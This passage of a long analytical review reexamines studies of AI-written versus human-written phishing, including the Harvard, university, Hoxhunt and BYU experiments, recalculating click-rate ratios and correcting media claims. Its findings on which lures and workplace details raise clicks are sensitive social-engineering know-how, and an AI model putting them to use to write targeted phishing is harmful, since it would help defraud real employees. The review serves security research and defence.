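The model's weak point is that it counts the half-hour for every recipient, as though the experts had written each person a new email, while the click rate comes from a single email sent to 24 people. Dividing the half-hour among those 24 turns the expert's loss of $31 an hour into a gain of about $48. AI would still lead, but by far less than 50 times. The published comparison is closer to the truth for a large, varied group of targets who would need different emails, but there is no evidence that the experts would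 still get a 54% click rate with such a group.

The authors don't show how they arrived at the headline figure of 50. The preprint's table has a close match. At the highest conversion rate and Russian wages, AI earned $338.60 an hour and the expert $6.10, a ratio of 55. For the journal version, they replaced the Russian wage with a lower global average but kept the headline figure at 50. The same comparison now gives 36. The comparison at the median conversion rate gives 82, but the expert's profit there is close to zero, so a small change in it would greatly change the ratio.

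The figure is also per hour of work. At the highest conversion rate and the global wage, AI phishing brings in about $5.70 per person targeted, and expert phishing $4.70. The advantage comes from how many people one attacker can reach with AI, so it depends on having that many people to target.

Building the tool took about 260 hours, which the authors value at $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker would need 2,832 targets to recover that sum at the highest conversion rate, 9,878 at the median and 45,860 at the lowest. By the article's own figures, each AI email saves about $1.04 compared with an expert one, so AI becomes more profitable than human experts after roughly 15,500 emails. The authors instead put that point at around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. The preprint's higher wage gives about 6,200, so they may not have updated the claim when they changed the wage.

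The researchers acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money, and that the profits may not last once people adapt. The ranking by profit is more reliable than the amounts. An email that costs a few cents and takes a minute of work can be worth sending even if it doesn't outperform an expert's.

### "54% against 12%"

The experiment's best-known result compares the AI emails with the control group and leaves out the human experts. This comparison first appears in the preprint's abstract, which describes the AI emails as on par with human experts and "350% better than the control group". Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) then gave click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for "standard attempts". These figures match the experiment's, but the report omits the human experts' 54%. Without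 it, the result is easy to retell as a comparison between AI and humans in which AI is four and a half times as good.

The 12% is for the control email, which advertised a paid workshop. The researchers had adapted it from spam in their own inboxes, toning it down until email services stopped blocking it. They did not intend it to represent a capable human attacker. The AI emails differed from it in author, lure and how much they revealed about the recipient. The expert email beat the control by just as much, so the gap shows how much better a well-targeted email does than ordinary spam, whether a person or an AI writes it.

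Even as a comparison with spam, "four and a half times" is an imprecise estimate, because only three people clicked on the control email. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14, and one more click on the control email would have cut the ratio from 4.7 to 3.5.

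## Field tests that sent the same message to many employees

The Harvard-led experiments had fewer than 30 people in each group, all of them volunteers who expected marketing. Employers can test far more people, because many already send their staff phishing simulations. These arrive in ordinary inboxes during the working day and reach people who would never sign up for a study. But researchers usually have to send everyone in a group the same email, sometimes with the recipient's name filled in, so the tests measure generic phishing or something close to it.

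### GPT-4 at a university, autumn 2023

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (Galiopoulos, Bethany and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of simulations at a large US public university with about 9,000 employees. People wrote the emails from January to October 2023, and GPT-4 wrote those for November. The researchers helped design only the October and November rounds, and compared AI with humans using those two months.

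Both rounds used lateral phishing. In October, half the staff got a fake request from their supervisor for pictures for a presentation, and the other half got a fake urgent request from human resources for their contact details. In November, GPT-4's supervisor email asked for ideas for a holiday party, and its other email announced new food options on campus. The researchers treated the human resources and food emails as a pair. They recorded who opened each email, who clicked the link, and who entered data on the linked page.

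| Email | Recipients | Opened | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, human (pictures) | 4,539 | 63.3% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervisor, GPT-4 (party) | 6,070 | 57.3% | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| Human resources, human | 4,317 | 56.2% | 15.1% | 6.8% |
| Food options, GPT-4 | 2,925 | 33.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| All human | 8,856 | 59.9% | 26.6% | 7.3% |
| All GPT-4 | 8,995 | 49.6% | 16.7% | 6.8% |

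GPT-4's emails did clearly worse than the human-written ones on clicks, with a parity ratio of 0.63 overall and 0.61 for the supervisor emails. But its supervisor email did better than the human one on data entry, with a ratio of 1.29 (95% interval 1.14 to 1.47), so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The lures may explain why the two measures disagree. Of the people who clicked on GPT-4's supervisor email, 44% entered data, compared with 21% for the human one. Someone with no pictures to upload might click on the human email out of curiosity and then stop, whereas anyone can answer GPT-4's request for party suggestions. If so, the AI's lead came from using a party as the lure, which the humans could just as easily have done.

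Galiopoulos and colleagues concluded that the two sides were closely aligned, based on data-entry totals of 7.3% and 6.8%. The parity ratio is 0.93, with a 90% interval of 0.85 to 1.02, which lies within the drug regulators' margin of 0.80 to 1.25. The study is one of the few large enough to establish equivalence by that standard.

But the total averages a 29% lead for GPT-4 with its supervisor email and a 97% deficit with its food email, so it depends on how many people got each. Two-thirds of GPT-4's recipients got the supervisor email, compared with about half of the recipients of human-written emails. If GPT-4's recipients had been split evenly, about 5.1% of them would have entered data, and the ratio would have fallen to about 0.70. The researchers attributed the food email's failure to its topic, which was less pressing than a request from human resources.

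The one-month gap between the two sides causes another problem, because the October round affected some of the people tested in November. The university assigned training to the 646 people who had entered data. In November, 15% of them entered data again, more than twice the rate for all staff. The researchers saw this as a sign that the training needed improvement, but there was no untrained group of equally susceptible people to show how much it helped. The result shows that some people are persistently easier to fool. Randomly assigning thousands of employees spreads such people evenly across the groups, but random assignment may not do so with only 25 people per group.

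### A retest with matched emails

The team's April 2025 revision, retitled *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, reports a much better comparison. GPT-4 and the university's communications professionals each wrote three emails: one posing as a message from a supervisor, one on a timely topic and one on a common topic. The team adjusted the human text to match the AI's and sent the emails to 9,129 people in a single short exercise. Using the same scenarios at the same time removed the earlier version's unrelated lures and gap in time.

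Galiopoulos and colleagues concluded that the AI emails were "as effective as, and in some cases even more effective than," the human ones. They marked the difference in clicks pooled across scenarios as statistically significant, with a t value of −1.84. The usual two-sided test requires a value beyond ±1.96, and theirs corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07. The difference would be significant only in a one-sided test, which is legitimate if the researchers predicted beforehand which emails would get more clicks.

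If each side had half the recipients, a t value of that size also means that the click rates differed by less than two percentage points, whatever their level. That gap is small in absolute terms, but the ratio between the rates could still be sizeable if few people clicked.

Matching the messages makes this the fairest of the field tests, but it also pushes the result towards a tie. The team asked people who had entered data why, and they mainly cited the sender, how relevant the message seemed and how urgent it was. The scenario largely determines all three before anyone starts writing, and adjusting one text to resemble the other removes some of the remaining differences. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could word a given request about as persuasively as people who write to staff for a living. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have come up with as good a request, or whether it could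 match a professional red team.

### One survey invitation at three companies

Weinz, Zannone and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats*, used the same method at three companies in Central Europe in the spring of 2024: a hospitality company with at most 250 employees, a financial company with about 1,500, and a manufacturer with more than 30,000. The hospitality company had never run a phishing simulation.

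The researchers chose ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo as the AI because it was free. They gave it public information about each company, such as press releases and LinkedIn posts, and it wrote an invitation to a staff survey on a topic the company cared about. They then added logos, images and a button. They modelled this on IBM's test but in effect reversed the roles, since humans had written the well-researched survey in IBM's test.

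For comparison, the researchers wrote an email in which they posed as the IT department, told recipients that their accounts were blocked, and asked them to set up multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They sent about 36,700 people one of the two emails, chosen at random.

| Company | Human email: clicks | AI email: clicks | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
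| Hospitality | 2 of 21 (9.5%) | 8 of 18 (44.4%) | 4.7 |
| Finance | 12 of 567 (2.1%) | 125 of 589 (21.2%) | 10.0 |
| Manufacturing | 936 of 17,751 (5.3%) | 499 of 17,753 (2.8%) | 0.53 |
| All three | 950 of 18,339 (5.2%) | 632 of 18,360 (3.4%) | 0.66 |

Weinz and colleagues count clicks as a share of the people who opened the email, which gives higher rates but the same winner at each company. The hospitality company's sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. The other two companies had clear but opposite results, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 5.6 to 18 at the financial company and 0.48 to 0.59 at the manufacturer. The overall ratio of 0.66 mostly reflects the manufacturer's result, since 97% of the recipients worked there.

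The same model, used in the same way, was thus ten times as effective as the human email at one company and about half as effective at another. The most convincing explanation for the finance result is that the human email made little sense to its readers. The researchers think employees there already used two-factor authentication, which the email asked them to set up. That would make its 2.1% baseline easy to beat.

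The manufacturer's low rate for the AI email has several possible causes. A single survey topic had to appeal to staff in many countries and jobs. Weinz and colleagues also suggest that these employees felt less attached to their company, but they infer this from how long people had worked there, as reported in a questionnaire that only 36 of the manufacturer's staff answered. They add that some recipients may have believed the invitation but not bothered to take part. If so, click rates understate how many people an optional request deceives, because a survey, unlike a blocked account, gives people no strong reason to act.

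The researchers chose not to run a significance test between the AI and human emails because they thought the emails differed in too many ways. They were right, since a test would have produced a tiny p-value at both large companies but shown only that one email did better than another.

The manufacturer's result looks less like a defeat for AI when reports are compared with clicks. There, 3,039 employees reported the human email and 1,637 reported the AI one, which is about 3.2 and 3.3 reports per click, respectively. An attacker who wanted as many victims as possible would have preferred the human email, but one who needed a few victims before the security team noticed would have had little reason to prefer either. At the financial company, the AI email drew ten times as many clicks as the human one but fewer reports, 182 against 241.

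### Many recipients, few emails

Weinz and colleagues also ran a comparison that shows how precise a large sample can be when only one thing changes. The companies' staff received 34,610 copies of the blocked-account email with a QR code in place of the button. Of those who opened the email, 8.0% followed the button and 7.8% the QR code. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points, and the two rates passed an equivalence test with a margin of one point. One flaw is that the manufacturer sent its QR-code emails in January, months before it sent the button emails to largely the same workforce. Even so, the researchers could attribute the near-identical rates to the button and the code, because the rest of the email was the same.

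Researchers need many emails from each side to learn whether AI writes better phishing than people do, because two people given the same brief will write different emails, and so will the same person on two different days. The university's first comparison had only two human emails and three from GPT-4, the retest had three from each, and each of the three companies had one AI email and one human text.

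The university's own records show that click rates depend heavily on the lure. All its emails from January to October 2023 were human-written, yet the monthly click rate ranged from 2.3% in August, when the lures were a password reset and a payment update, to 26.6% in October. Click rates for GPT-4's emails varied almost as widely within one month: 4.0% of recipients clicked on its food email and 25.6% on one version of its party email. The gap between the human and AI totals, 26.6% against 16.7%, is much smaller than either range, so it could easily have come from the lures alone.

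Sending these few emails to ten times as many people would show more precisely how often they succeed, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about how well the next email written by an AI or a person would do.

The party email also allows a cleaner comparison, because GPT-4 wrote one version that addressed recipients by first name and another that addressed the whole team. The team version drew more clicks (25.6% against 20.1%), and about as many people entered data. Adding a name did not make generic phishing more effective, at least in this case. Brachten (2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, found something similar at a professional services company, where emails tailored to the organisation got more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual.

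Brachten also reported that emails personalised by OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, clearly outperformed a historical benchmark of generic emails. The two sets of emails differed in date and personalisation as well as authorship, so the result is only weak evidence that AI writes better than people, though it is good evidence that tailored emails work.

Comparing click rates between studies is even riskier. Weinz and colleagues compare their results with a click rate of about 11%, which they attribute to AI emails in both IBM's test and the Harvard-led experiment of 2024. The figure is right for IBM's test, but in the Harvard-led experiment 11.5% was the click rate for the adapted spam, and the AI emails reached 54%.

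### Whether AI had reached parity in generic phishing by 2025

AI can probably word a phishing message about as well as people can. In the university's matched retest, GPT-4 came within two points of communications professionals when both wrote for the same scenarios. The retest compared only three pairs of emails at one university, so it is weak evidence for a general claim. The other field tests don't contradict that claim, because none of them held the lure constant.

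The field tests that sent the same message to many employees don't show a crossing either. IBM's 2023 test of ChatGPT gave a parity ratio of 0.79. GPT-4's first round at the university gave 0.63 for clicks, and ChatGPT 3.5 gave ratios from 0.53 to 10.0 in 2024. The ratio didn't rise with the strength of the model, as it should have if better models had been driving these results. The highest ratio came from ChatGPT 3.5, which was weaker than GPT-4, at a company where the human email was a poor fit.

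These tests hardly measured how well AI chooses a lure, which is a separate skill from wording the email. At the university, people decided that GPT-4 should write about a party and about food. At the three companies, ChatGPT picked topics from each company's posts, but the researchers had already decided on a survey. The lure seems to matter more than the wording, so people still did much of the work that determined whether an AI email succeeded.

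AI-written phishing may be useful to attackers even if it doesn't match human-written phishing. At the manufacturer, ChatGPT's survey invitation did only about half as well as the human email, but 243 employees still submitted their login details.

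## Hoxhunt's repeated tests, 2023 to 2025

Most of the field tests so far measured a single point in time, and comparing them means comparing different staff, lures and models. Hoxhunt repeated its test on its own training platform and published results for March 2023, November 2024 and March 2025. Its red teams beat its AI in the first two rounds and the AI won the third, so this is the series with a reported crossing.

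### The three rounds

In the first round, Hoxhunt gave its social engineers and ChatGPT 3.5 the same brief and one afternoon to turn it into phishing emails, then used four emails from each. It kept the emails to simple text with little branding because ChatGPT couldn't copy logos. Hoxhunt sent them to 53,127 users in more than 100 countries. The humans' lead was largest among Swedish users, while ChatGPT did best against Americans.

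Hoxhunt (2023) announced the result on 15 March, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, under the title "Humans 1, AI 0". Infosecurity Magazine's *Humans Still More Effective Than ChatGPT at Phishing* noted that the test predated GPT-4's release and that Hoxhunt expected models to get better at tricking people.

For the later rounds, Hoxhunt built an agent, codenamed JKR, that wrote simulated phishing emails aimed at particular users. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 of these emails in each round. The recipients worked for Hoxhunt's customers and were used to being tested. Simulations are usually ten days apart, according to Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026).

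| | March 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI click rate | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human click rate | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| Parity ratio R | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| ln R | −0.37 | −0.09 | +0.21 |

Because few people clicked on either kind of email, AI's 24% lead in March 2025 amounts to about five extra clicks per thousand emails.

Hoxhunt's published rates are rounded, so they don't reproduce all its comparisons exactly. For November 2024, rates of 2.1% for AI and 2.3% for humans put AI 8.7% behind, but Hoxhunt reports 10%. Rounding can explain the difference, since the unrounded rates could put AI anywhere from 4% to 13% behind. For March 2025, Hoxhunt reports AI's lead as 23.3% in one place and 23.8% in another, while the published rates put it at 23.6%.

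### The "55% improvement"

Hoxhunt summed up the series by saying that AI had improved by 55% relative to its red teams. It got this number by adding the 31% deficit of 2023 to the 24% lead of 2025. AI went from 69% of the human click rate to 124% of it, a rise of 55 percentage points. The relative increase is about 80%, so Hoxhunt's figure understates the improvement.

Hoxhunt also calculated the change from the humans' side, where a 44.8% lead became a 19% deficit, and called this a "142% decline". It got that figure by a different method, dividing the 64-point change by the original lead of 44.8. The same method would have given AI an improvement of 177%. The human-to-AI ratio actually fell by 44%, from 1.45 to 0.81. The log scale avoids this confusion because the change is 0.58 in AI's favour whichever side is the baseline.

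Hoxhunt made a similar slip in 2023. It correctly reported that its social engineers had outperformed ChatGPT by about 45%, but later in the same article it gave their lead as 69%, which is ChatGPT's click rate as a percentage of the humans'.

The 55% figure became more misleading when SecurityWeek reported that agentic AI had "improved spear phishing effectiveness by 55% since 2023", leaving out the words "relative to human red teams". AI's click rate had fallen slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%, but a reader would assume that AI-written emails were fooling 55% more people.

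### AI's gain and the humans' decline

A parity ratio can rise because AI's click rate goes up or because the human one goes down. Logarithms make it possible to separate the two:

change in ln R = ln(new AI rate / old AI rate) − ln(new human rate / old human rate)

From March 2023 to March 2025, the AI term is ln(2.78/2.9) = −0.04 and the human term is ln(2.25/4.2) = −0.62. Subtracting the human term from the AI term gives −0.04 + 0.62 = +0.58.

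| Period | Change in ln R | From the AI click rate | From the human click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to November 2024 | +0.28 | −0.32 | +0.60 |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | +0.30 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Whole series | +0.58 | −0.04 | +0.62 |

AI overtook humans over the two years because the click rate for human-written emails fell by almost half, while the rate for AI-written emails fell only slightly. If the human rate had stayed at 4.2%, AI's 2.78% in March 2025 would have produced an AI-to-human ratio of 0.66, lower than in 2023. The rates don't suggest that an AI-written email was more likely to fool one of Hoxhunt's users in 2025 than two years earlier.

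AI may still have improved. The split doesn't show why the human click rate fell, and the published rates fit two explanations. Users may have become more careful, so that an email of any given quality drew 46% fewer clicks. In that case, ChatGPT's 2023 emails would have had a click rate of about 1.6% in 2025, and the agent's 2.78% would be a large improvement. But if users were no more careful than before and the red teams' emails had become weaker, AI overtook the red teams without improving.

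The last step, from November 2024 to March 2025, is easier to interpret because users had only a few months to change and both rounds tested versions of the same agent. The click rate for human-written emails hardly moved, while the rate for AI-written emails rose by about a third, from roughly 1,470 clicks per 70,000 emails to 1,950. If recipients responded independently, the 95% interval for that rise is 24% to 42%, so chance differences between recipients can't explain it. Rounding can't either, since it leaves AI's contribution between 0.26 and 0.31. This is good evidence that the agent got better at attracting clicks, though the time of year or a different mix of lures may also have contributed.

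### Hoxhunt's reply and Osterman's

Hoxhunt argues that the click rates matter less than how AI did relative to the red teams. It also cautions that the 2023 rates are not an "apples to apples" reference point for 2025, because it switched from ChatGPT prompts to an agent.

The first argument is sound as long as whatever changed between rounds affected both kinds of email equally. The caution about 2023 is also fair, but it weakens Hoxhunt's headline figure of 55%, which depends on a ratio calculated from the 2023 rates. If those rates aren't comparable with the 2025 rates, the ratio has the same problem. Only the comparison between November 2024 and March 2025 avoids it, and the parity ratio rose by about 35% over that period.

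Osterman Research also found the absolute click rates interesting, and interpreted the fall in the rate for human-written phishing emails as a sign that users had improved. It noted that all the users had trained on Hoxhunt's platform, and wanted to see the same test on people with "compliance-based" training, Hoxhunt's name for the conventional training it competes with. That would help to show whether Hoxhunt's training had caused the fall. If the click rate among conventionally trained staff had also halved, the cause would more likely be something that affected everyone, such as growing awareness of phishing.

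Osterman also concluded that people had become better at detecting AI-written messages, because AI's click rate never returned to its 2023 level. This conclusion is less convincing, since the 2.9% rate was for four ChatGPT emails and the 2.78% rate was for an agent's emails. Comparing the two rates doesn't show how users' reactions to the same kind of email changed. The click rate rose between the two rounds that used the agent.

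### Why the human click rate may have fallen

Some evidence supports Osterman's reading of the human emails. In the first round, Hoxhunt found click rates of over 14% among less trained users and between 2% and 4% among experienced ones. Baker and Cartier give an average of 3% after a year of training, and add that the simulations get harder as users improve. With differences this large, the overall click rate depends heavily on how long the average recipient has been in training.

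Hoxhunt hasn't published that average for any round. Its user base grew from 1.5 million in 2023 to about 2.5 million in 2025, so it must have included many newcomers, who by themselves should have raised click rates. Either the other users improved enough to outweigh the newcomers, or something else reduced clicks on human-written emails.

The emails themselves are an obvious candidate. In 2023 the human side was four plain emails, written to a shared brief in an afternoon. Hoxhunt describes the human-written emails of the later rounds only as the work of elite red teams. It also says that the agent replaced "traditional attack libraries", which suggests that the human side came from Hoxhunt's existing stock of simulations.

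If so, familiarity may have caused some of the decline. Hoxhunt's *Fight AI with AI*, a product page for the agent, warns that when programmes reuse a few templates, employees "learn to recognize the test rather than the threat". The company is describing its competitors, but the argument applies to any set of emails sent repeatedly. Users who had learned the habits of Hoxhunt's human writers might not have recognised the agent's emails as tests. AI would then have had an advantage because its emails were new, and its lead should shrink as users got used to them.

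Hoxhunt could have tested this by including the eight emails from 2023 in each later round and sending them to users who hadn't seen them. Any change in those emails' click rates would have come from the users or their circumstances, because the writing would have been identical. Hoxhunt could then have subtracted that change from the results for the new emails.

### Novices and experienced users

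In November 2024, AI was better at fooling novices, but Hoxhunt reports that human-written emails were "much more effective" against people with more than six months of training. By March 2025, AI did at least as well as the red teams against users at every skill level.

That second result is the strongest evidence for the crossing. If AI matches or beats the red teams within every group, an influx of novices can't have put AI ahead by itself. But Hoxhunt hasn't released the click rate or the number of people for each group, so we can't tell how strong this evidence is. For example, a finding that AI and the red teams were "equally effective" against experienced users would be more precise if it came from 20,000 users than from 500.

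November's pattern may also reflect how Hoxhunt assigned the human-written emails rather than AI's skill. Hoxhunt's platform normally gives easy simulations to beginners and hard ones to people who have done well. If Hoxhunt assigned the human-written emails this way but not the agent's, novices would have received easy human-written emails and experienced users hard ones, while both groups received AI emails of ordinary difficulty. AI would then have won among novices and lost among experienced users even if both sides wrote equally well. Hoxhunt doesn't state how it assigned the human-written emails or whether it matched their difficulty to the agent's.

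### What the agent was doing

The AI side changed even more than the human one. In 2023, Hoxhunt used a single prompt and acknowledged that it hadn't yet learned to write good ones. The agent's developers kept revising it, so its click rates measure a company's AI project at two stages, including the work of the people who ran it. It's unclear from them how much of the gain came from better language models, particularly as Hoxhunt doesn't name the models the agent used.

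The agent had two tasks. In one, it had to invent the attack most likely to get a particular user to click, which meant choosing the lure as well as wording the email. Most field tests left the choice of lure to people. In the other task, the agent had to make an existing human-written attack more targeted and effective.

When the agent improves a human's email, the result is the joint work of human and AI. Hoxhunt gives a single AI click rate for each round, with no breakdown by task, so the AI's lead in March 2025 might have come entirely from this joint work. For example, if half of the agent's emails were improved human ones and 3.31% of their recipients clicked, the emails it wrote from scratch would need a click rate of only 2.25%, the same as the red teams', to produce the overall 2.78%. It is just as possible that the agent did best when it wrote from scratch.

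Separate results would also show what AI editing adds when the lure stays much the same, if Hoxhunt sent both the original and the improved version of the same attack to randomly chosen users. That comparison would be a larger version of the matched retest at the US university.

Choice of lure alone could account for a lead of this size. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) lists fake internal messages, such as notices from HR or IT, as the most-clicked type of simulation, with a click rate of 7.4%. If the agent wrote no better than the red teams but used these lures in an extra tenth of its emails, its overall click rate would rise from 2.25% to about 2.77%. That would still be a real advantage if the agent had worked out for itself that such lures succeed, but it would mean much less if a developer had put the advice in the prompt.

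### The missing half of the comparison

Hoxhunt reports the number of AI simulations in the later rounds but not the number of human-written ones. This probably doesn't matter much for March 2025. With about 1,950 clicks on AI simulations, the 95% interval for the parity ratio excludes 1 as long as more than about 3,900 people received human-written ones, and Hoxhunt was drawing on a pool of 2.5 million. If that group numbered 70,000, as the AI group did, the interval would run from 1.16 to 1.32.

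These calculations account only for chance variation in who received the emails. Chance variation in which emails each side sent is a bigger concern, and judging it requires the number of distinct messages, which Hoxhunt has published only for 2023. If the agent wrote a new email for every recipient, it could have produced 70,000, far more than the handful in other field tests and enough for a good estimate of how its emails perform on average. But if the red teams used a dozen templates, the human click rate would depend on those dozen, however many people received them.

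It is also unclear how Hoxhunt chose who received the agent's emails. Without random assignment, the two groups might have differed from the start, for example if customers volunteered for the AI emails or if the agent's emails went to users who had already chosen harder training. Hoxhunt's commercial version of the agent runs in "Spicy Mode", a setting that sends users the most challenging simulations. People who train in that mode are probably better than average at spotting phishing, so testing the agent on them would have made it look less effective, while testing it on new customers would have made it look more effective.

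Hoxhunt also recorded how often users reported each kind of email, but it hasn't published those rates for the later rounds. If the agent's extra clicks in 2025 came with many extra reports, its 24% lead would be less useful to an attacker.

Hoxhunt has published inconsistent sizes for its tests. The 2025 article describes the first round as a test on more than 2.5 million people, although Hoxhunt had 1.5 million users in 2023 and tested 53,127 of them. Hoxhunt's *AI Phishing Attacks Now 24% More Effective Than Humans*, a podcast page about the March 2025 result, refers to more than 50,000 simulations instead of 70,000. Hoxhunt's *Applying Agentic AI in Spear Phishing and Cyber Training* (2025), a webinar advertisement, calls the series the largest AI phishing experiment ever conducted, "spanning millions of users". Hoxhunt selected its sample from millions of users, but at most 70,000 people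 can have received the agent's emails in either of the later rounds.

### A company with something to sell

Hoxhunt sells the kind of training it recommends in response to these results. In the article announcing the crossing, the company advises organisations to replace compliance-based training with adaptive programmes, and at the end it advertises the agent as part of its product. It helps Hoxhunt market that product to find that AI has become more dangerous but that people with the right training can resist it.

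Hoxhunt does not publish only alarming results. In 2023 it reported that humans had beaten AI at phishing, and it told the security industry to "dial down" the fear around ChatGPT. But in its press release, Hoxhunt still presented the result as showing a need for faster change in security behaviour, which is what it offers, so it had a commercial reason to publish whichever side won.

A subtler problem is that Hoxhunt could choose when to announce a result. It describes the work as continuous, with the agent improving all the time, but it has published only three rounds, 20 months and then four months apart. If it compared the two sides regularly and announced the result as soon as AI was clearly ahead, it probably did so in a month when the AI's lures happened to be unusually good or the humans' unusually poor. The next result would then tend to be less impressive even if the agent stayed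 just as good. Hoxhunt could remove this doubt by fixing the dates of the rounds beforehand or by publishing every comparison it made.

### Was there a fourth round?

Osterman Research wrote in 2025 that Hoxhunt's next result would be the most interesting. Repeating the test in six months could show whether AI's click rate had risen above 2.78% or people had learned to spot its emails.

In July 2026, Hoxhunt updated its product page to say that its agents had beaten elite red teams "in our 2026 testing". It gave no click rates, dates or sample sizes, and cited its *Phishing Trends Report 2026* as the source. Neither the web edition of the report, by Baker and Cartier, nor Hoxhunt's list of its key findings includes a contest between AI and a red team. Their findings about AI concern the share of real phishing emails that show signs of AI writing.

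The 2026 claim may refer to an unpublished round, or the company may have redated the old result. A second win would matter because a crossing requires the parity ratio to stay above 1, and Hoxhunt has published click rates for only one round where the ratio exceeded 1.

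## Studies that ask people to judge messages

Researchers need an employer's cooperation to send phishing simulations, and few employers would allow emails that exploit their employees' hobbies or friendships. Some researchers therefore show people the messages and ask what they would do. They can then use personal details without deceiving anyone, test many messages on the same readers, and ask those readers for their reasons. But this method measures only what people say they would do. The best-known study of this kind, by Francia and colleagues at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah, tested text messages and got wide press coverage in September 2026.

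### Twelve messages on a table

The BYU team calls its method the Threshold Ranking Approach for Personalized Deception, or TRAPD. Forty-one volunteers supplied personal details, including their hobbies, workplace and something they had recently posted about on social media. GPT-4 and a group of students then wrote text messages for each volunteer from the same short instructions. About a month later, 25 of the volunteers came back for an interview.

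Each participant got 12 printed messages, six written by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least likely to make them click, and marked the point above which they would click. The interviewer had not yet told them that the messages were phishing or that AI had written any of them. After they explained their ranking, the interviewer told them that AI had written at least one message and asked them to identify which messages were AI-written.

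This design avoids the main weakness of the field tests, which sent only a few different emails to thousands of people. The BYU study compared 150 AI messages with 150 student messages, and the student messages came from a pool of 99 authors, so one unusually effective message could not have decided the result. Every participant also judged both kinds of message, so an unusually trusting person would have raised both scores.

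The two sides still didn't compete on equal terms. The students had taken classes on phishing but had only about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The researchers rejected a third of the 363 messages the students submitted, mostly because they were incomplete, didn't ask the reader to click or were otherwise unusable, but picked GPT-4's messages at random, which gave the students an advantage. The links probably favoured GPT-4, which usually made up its own. Where students had left a placeholder, the researchers inserted a generic shortened link, and ten of the 25 participants said such links worried them.

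### A lead of ten messages

Participants would have clicked on 42 of GPT-4's messages (28.0%) and 32 of the students' (21.3%), a difference compatible with a tie. The rankings were even closer, with an average position out of 12 of 6.41 for GPT-4's messages and 6.59 for the students'.

Some of GPT-4's small lead may come from the length of its messages, which were about 40% longer. People more often intended to click on longer messages. Accounting for length and topic reduced GPT-4's advantage in the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) from 43% to 16%. Writing longer messages may be part of GPT-4's skill, but students might also have written more with more time.

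The topic mattered more than the author. Participants would have clicked on 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about their hobbies and 17% of those based on their social media posts. This fits the field tests, where the lure also seemed to matter more than who wrote the email.

Judging by the width of the published interval, a study would need roughly 105 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between GPT-4 and the students if the true gap is 6.7 points. The BYU team would have needed new human-written messages for each added participant, because the students had written theirs for the original volunteers.

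### The results in the news

The final paper appeared on 1 August 2026, and BYU publicised it the following month. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones. Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported that AI often exceeded humans in deceptiveness. The final sample is the same 25 people, so neither claim comes from a larger study. Francia and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish that AI or human messages were more convincing, or that the two were equally convincing. The study also began about three years before the announcement, so it provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

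Both articles also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans about 80% of the time. In the published results, GPT-4 got more intended clicks from 12 participants, the students got more from seven, and six were tied. GPT-4 matched or beat the students with 18 of the 25 people, or 72%. Ties count for both sides, so the students also matched or beat GPT-4 with 13, or 52%. The 80% may come from an earlier version of the paper, in which the BYU researchers put the likelihood that AI outperforms humans at 80%. That figure was their confidence about the average result, not the share of participants with whom AI won.

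### As convincing as a person, or mistaken for one

When participants guessed who had written each message, they were right 156 times out of 300, or 52.0%. The 95% interval runs from 44.6% to 59.3%, so they might have had some ability to tell, but not much.

Passing for human writing is a different kind of parity from being equally convincing. People can be fooled by a message that is obviously AI-written, since real companies use AI to write to their customers. They can also ignore one that passes for a person's, and participants would have ignored 72% of GPT-4's messages. KSL quoted BYU's warning that people "may no longer be able to recognize AI-generated phishing" from the writing alone. The study supports this only in the sense that readers couldn't tell AI-written phishing from human-written phishing. It included no genuine messages, so it didn't test whether readers could tell those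 from phishing.

The messages were fairly easy to tell apart. Emojis appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students', so attributing every message with an emoji to AI and every other message to a person would have been right 82% of the time. Only five participants mentioned emojis as a clue, and three of them took emojis as a sign of a human author, partly because they weren't sure AI could use them. A simple text classifier did better than the participants. The researchers trained it on the messages for 20 people and tested it on those for the other five, and it could distinguish GPT-4's messages from the students'.

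A filter might be able to use such differences, at least until the next model writes in another style. They are much less useful to the recipient, who needs to know whether the message is honest. Several participants treated perfect grammar as a sign of AI and mistakes as a sign of a person, but a scammer can send messages with or without mistakes.

### Which workplace details persuade

The same BYU group ran a larger survey, *Engineered Persuasion*, to find out which personal details make AI-written phishing convincing. The researchers asked 180 American workers about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write eight emails for each of them. Two emails used only the employer's name, and the others used progressively more information. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

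| Information available to GPT-4o | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The survey included no human-written emails, so it can't give a parity ratio. It does show how much information helps an AI system. Intended clicks rose most when the coworker and the project were added.

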